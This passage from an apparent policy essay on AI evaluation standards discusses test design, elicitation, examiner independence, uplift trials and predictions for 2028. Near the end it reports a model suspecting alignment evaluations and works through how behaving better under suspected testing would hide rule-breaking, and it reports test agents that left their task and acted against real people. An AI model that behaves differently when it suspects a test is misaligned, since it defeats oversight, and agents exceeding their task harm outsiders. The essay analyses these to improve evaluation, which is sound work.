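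Giving the model weaker tools can do the same damage. If it succeeds only 0.5% of the time without its hacking software, 200 attempts reveal the ability 63% of the time, about as often as 50 attempts with the software. The pass mark can also undo the benefit of a long test. With a limit of 5%, a model may succeed ten times in 200 attempts and still pass. A model with a 2% success rate would average four successes and pass more than 99% of the time.

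More attempts help only if they are independent. A model might have an average success rate of 2% because it always breaks into one network in 50 and never into the others. If the examiner ran it 200 times against a network it can't enter, every attempt would fail and the examiner wouldn't learn that it can break into others. The examiner would need to test more networks instead, so a good standard has to specify the number of tasks as well as the number of attempts.

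### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning and has no dangerous tasks, but its results show how much one setting can change a score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

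Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Someone arguing that Anthropic had the better model could cite the standard results, while someone who favoured OpenAI could cite its model's perfect score on an adapted set-up. Both numbers would be accurate, but the perfect score allows a fair comparison only if Fable also gets an adapted set-up.

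Testing every model with the same set-up makes sense for ranking products. For a dangerous ability, a set-up adapted to each model is more informative, because attackers will also look for whatever makes the model work best. Evaluators call this search elicitation. If a standard required an identical set-up for the sake of fairness, its tests could seriously underestimate what some models can do.

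### Six predictions for the end of 2028

Each mechanism from the earlier cases suggests a prediction about AI evaluation. The percentages are rough judgements.

| Mechanism | Prediction for the end of 2028 | Visible sign | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | If an ISO or NIST text sets a numerical limit on danger, the leading models on sale will already meet it (75%) | Drafters choose the figure after seeing developers' scores | A limit that a leading model fails, still unchanged a year later |
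| Optional test | Developers can skip the dangerous-capability test and still claim to follow the main evaluation standard (70%) | "Shall" becomes "should", or the test moves to an advisory annex | Nobody can claim compliance without running the test |
| Procedure in place of result | The first certificates for evaluating leading models depend on plans and records, with no required score (80%) | Certificates that describe a process and give no results | A certificate that depends on a score in a specified test |
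| Examiner chosen by the developer | Developers choose and pay for most outside assessments made under a standard (75%) | A list of approved assessors from which developers pick | A public body assigns assessors and repeats some of their tests |
| Tests picked to fail rivals | The US centre publishes more full safety assessments of Chinese models than of American ones (80%) | The choice of tests becomes public only with the results | The same tests, announced beforehand, with full results for both countries |
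| International text used as a ceiling | A government cites an international evaluation text against a stricter foreign rule (40%) | Trade deals that oblige countries to accept tests done under that text | Countries adopt stricter tests and no exporter's government objects on this ground |

If ISO and NIST set no limit at all by then, the first prediction will remain untested. That is quite possible.

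### Limits that products already meet

The weakened radio ciphers had a measurable level of security that negotiators could lower. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the developers' own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then disclose the adjustment and make sure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

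These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI applies them itself. If several companies had similar clauses, one careless release could give all the others a reason to relax their safety requirements.

A committee that wanted a strict limit would also find that some products already exceed it. The best American models complete most of the steps in a simulated attack on a company network, so a low limit on that ability would ban them. The drafters would more likely allow the ability and require a minimum level of safeguards, such as the share of malicious requests a model must refuse. That could be a reasonable choice, provided the figure came from an estimate of the harm rather than from what current products achieve.

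There is some evidence against this prediction. According to the November proposal, shared rules would let a lab hold back without falling behind its rivals, and OpenAI says it weakened its competitive position by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. In September OpenAI also promised to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. In China, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) called for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to that report, though it does not represent the position of any company or country. It is also easier to support thresholds in general than to agree to a particular number.

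### Tests that developers may skip or ignore

The US government has so far preferred voluntary testing, and has sometimes backed away from even that. CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 President Trump scrapped an order that would have created a voluntary review process for AI models, on the day he was due to sign it. In September he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

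OpenAI's position is harder to classify. It asked Congress for compulsory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Less than two weeks later, it proposed non-binding global standards. The two requests are compatible, since an American law would also bind OpenAI's American rivals, while an international approval system could give foreign governments a say over OpenAI's releases. If Congress passed such a law, the optional-test prediction would probably fail for the United States.

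Much would depend on the details of the evaluation requirement. In June the Institute for Security and Technology examined an earlier OpenAI blueprint, whose central measure was a compulsory evaluation by the US government's testing centre before release. The evaluator could not block the release, so developers had to take the test but did not have to pass it. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. 5G has a similar gap, because phones must support protections that operators do not have to turn on.

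### Plans and records instead of scores

NIST's AI 200-2 draft gives early evidence that evaluation could follow ISO 9000 and ISO/IEC 42001. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft offers a four-stage method for building customised assessments, so that organisations need not rely on "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bank need different tests of whether an AI system suits their work. The case for customised tests is weaker for dangerous abilities, because the objectives of the company that built a model don't affect a stranger who wants to attack a power station. A common test would protect the public better there, and would also stop a developer from designing a test that its own model was sure to pass.

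Governments seem to find it easier to create institutions than tests, too. The World Internet Conference's report assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential testing.

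The Appia Foundation could prove this prediction wrong. OpenAI helped to found Appia, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Certificates will provide more information than ISO 9000 certificates do if those criteria include required scores and fixed test settings, but not if they only require a developer to have an evaluation policy and follow it.

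### Who will examine the models

Appia's plans rely on third parties to check conformity. From the start, an AI scheme could assign assessors at random, pay them centrally and recheck their work, as the Gujarat pollution trial did, before they come to depend on a few large clients. There are so few leading developers that losing one as a client could ruin a small testing firm, so the temptation to please them is unusually strong.

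The government could do the testing instead, but the American centre, CAISSI, is poorly equipped for it. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job in April within days of starting, the next one resigned after a few months, and there has been no permanent director since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer seems to want a capable public examiner. But if the centre can't keep up with new releases, developers will have to use private firms or go without outside testing.

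A public examiner can also face pressure from its own government. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes critics who worry that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, and others who argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result. But NIST still lists American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks, so an honest result could be inconvenient for the officials who oversee the centre.

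### Which models get a public report

An evaluation office can favour domestic products more subtly than China's WAPI rule did, by choosing between set-ups like the two for ARC-AGI-3 or by publishing more about one country's products. The model assessments that NIST lists among the centre's releases since June 2025 focus on Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

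The centre may have innocent reasons for disclosing less about American models. It tests them under voluntary agreements, which may limit what it can reveal, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Whatever the reason, buyers can read about the faults of a Chinese model but have to rely on what American developers say about theirs.

OpenAI's September proposal says that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a stronger incentive to adopt them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for an American-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This could spread strict tests quickly, since few countries would want to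 lose access to the best models. But it would also give the forum's leading members a powerful way to exclude competitors, so outsiders would need to be able to repeat the tests.

### An international text as a legal ceiling

The sardines and beef hormone disputes showed that countries can use an international standard to challenge a stricter national rule. The United States is well placed to supply the text of such a standard for AI evaluation. NIST says the network's preliminary consensus reflects many of the American centre's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft. The network's list has no special status in trade law, because not every country can join, but its members could take the agreed wording to ISO. China could do the same with its own guideline.

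An agreement that nearly every country accepts could have the most legal weight but the fewest safety limits. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that safety thresholds are best suited to a group of countries with similar values and attitudes to risk, and that a group including both China and the United States is better suited to subjects such as incident response plans. Later talks between American and Chinese officials fit this view. In September, they discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*.

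The likelihood is still only 40%, because ISO works slowly and it is unclear how far trade law on goods covers AI services. A standard's drafters could also prevent the problem by stating that its tests are a minimum and that governments may require more.

### How a test can fail with nobody weakening it

The comparison with older standards is limited because AI models change much faster. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Eight months later, one scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Committees typically revise ISO standards every five years, although they can start earlier. TETRA's designers could predict roughly how quickly computers would get faster. An AI standards committee that chose a suitable task in 2026 might find by 2027 that every new model could do it, or that attackers had moved on to something the test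 didn't cover.

AI also has no agreed unit like the bits of an encryption key. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, used alongside other tests, as a common measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they refuse to do.

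A benchmark score is also ambiguous. NIST's AI 800-3 separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as ExecutiveGov explains. A model that answers 40 of 50 questions correctly scores 80% on that set, but its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be between about 69% and 91%. A developer whose model is near a pass mark of 75% could therefore pass or fail depending on which questions were in the set.

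Uplift is closer to a direct measure of danger, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. If 40% of those with the model complete a task and 30% of those without it do, the uplift is ten percentage points. A trial with 50 people in each group would detect that difference only about 18% of the time, while one with 350 in each would detect it about 80% of the time. The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If a rival's free model raises that group's success rate to 38%, the measured uplift falls to two points, although the new model is just as useful to an attacker as before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for such trials, which should at least make these choices easier to compare.

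Unlike a cipher, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as it does on a police radio, an AI model can recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. If a model did behave better when it suspected a test, examiners could greatly underestimate how often it breaks its rules in real use. Suppose a model breaks its rules 5% of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, examiners would measure a rate of 0.2%. If it suspected a test in only 10% of real uses, the rate there would be 4.5%, more than 20 times higher.

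The factory managers in Karachi who put up first-aid boxes before inspections created a similar problem, but an inspector could deal with that by arriving unannounced. A model may recognise a test from artificial details in the task, so examiners need more realistic tasks or ways to study the model's reasoning, and stricter wording in the standard would not provide either.

Evaluators sometimes have to change the settings for safety, too. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and acted against real people. It had given them internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened that access before resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Restricting internet access could make a model look less capable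 than it would be in an attacker's hands, but trade had nothing to do with the decision. If a future standard gave agents fewer tools, that would therefore be weak evidence of commercial pressure unless the records showed who had asked for the change and why.

Examiners can tell whether a better score comes from a weaker test or a changed model by running the old and new versions of the test on the same model. If the model repeatedly fails the old version and passes the new one, the test has become more lenient. If it gets the same result on both, a newer model's better score must have come from the model, perhaps including its ability to recognise the test. If a standards body published this comparison with every revision, outsiders could see whether it had given up some of the protection. In January NIST published a possible approach for checking whether AI standards meet their goals, which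 include promoting competition and minimising harm.
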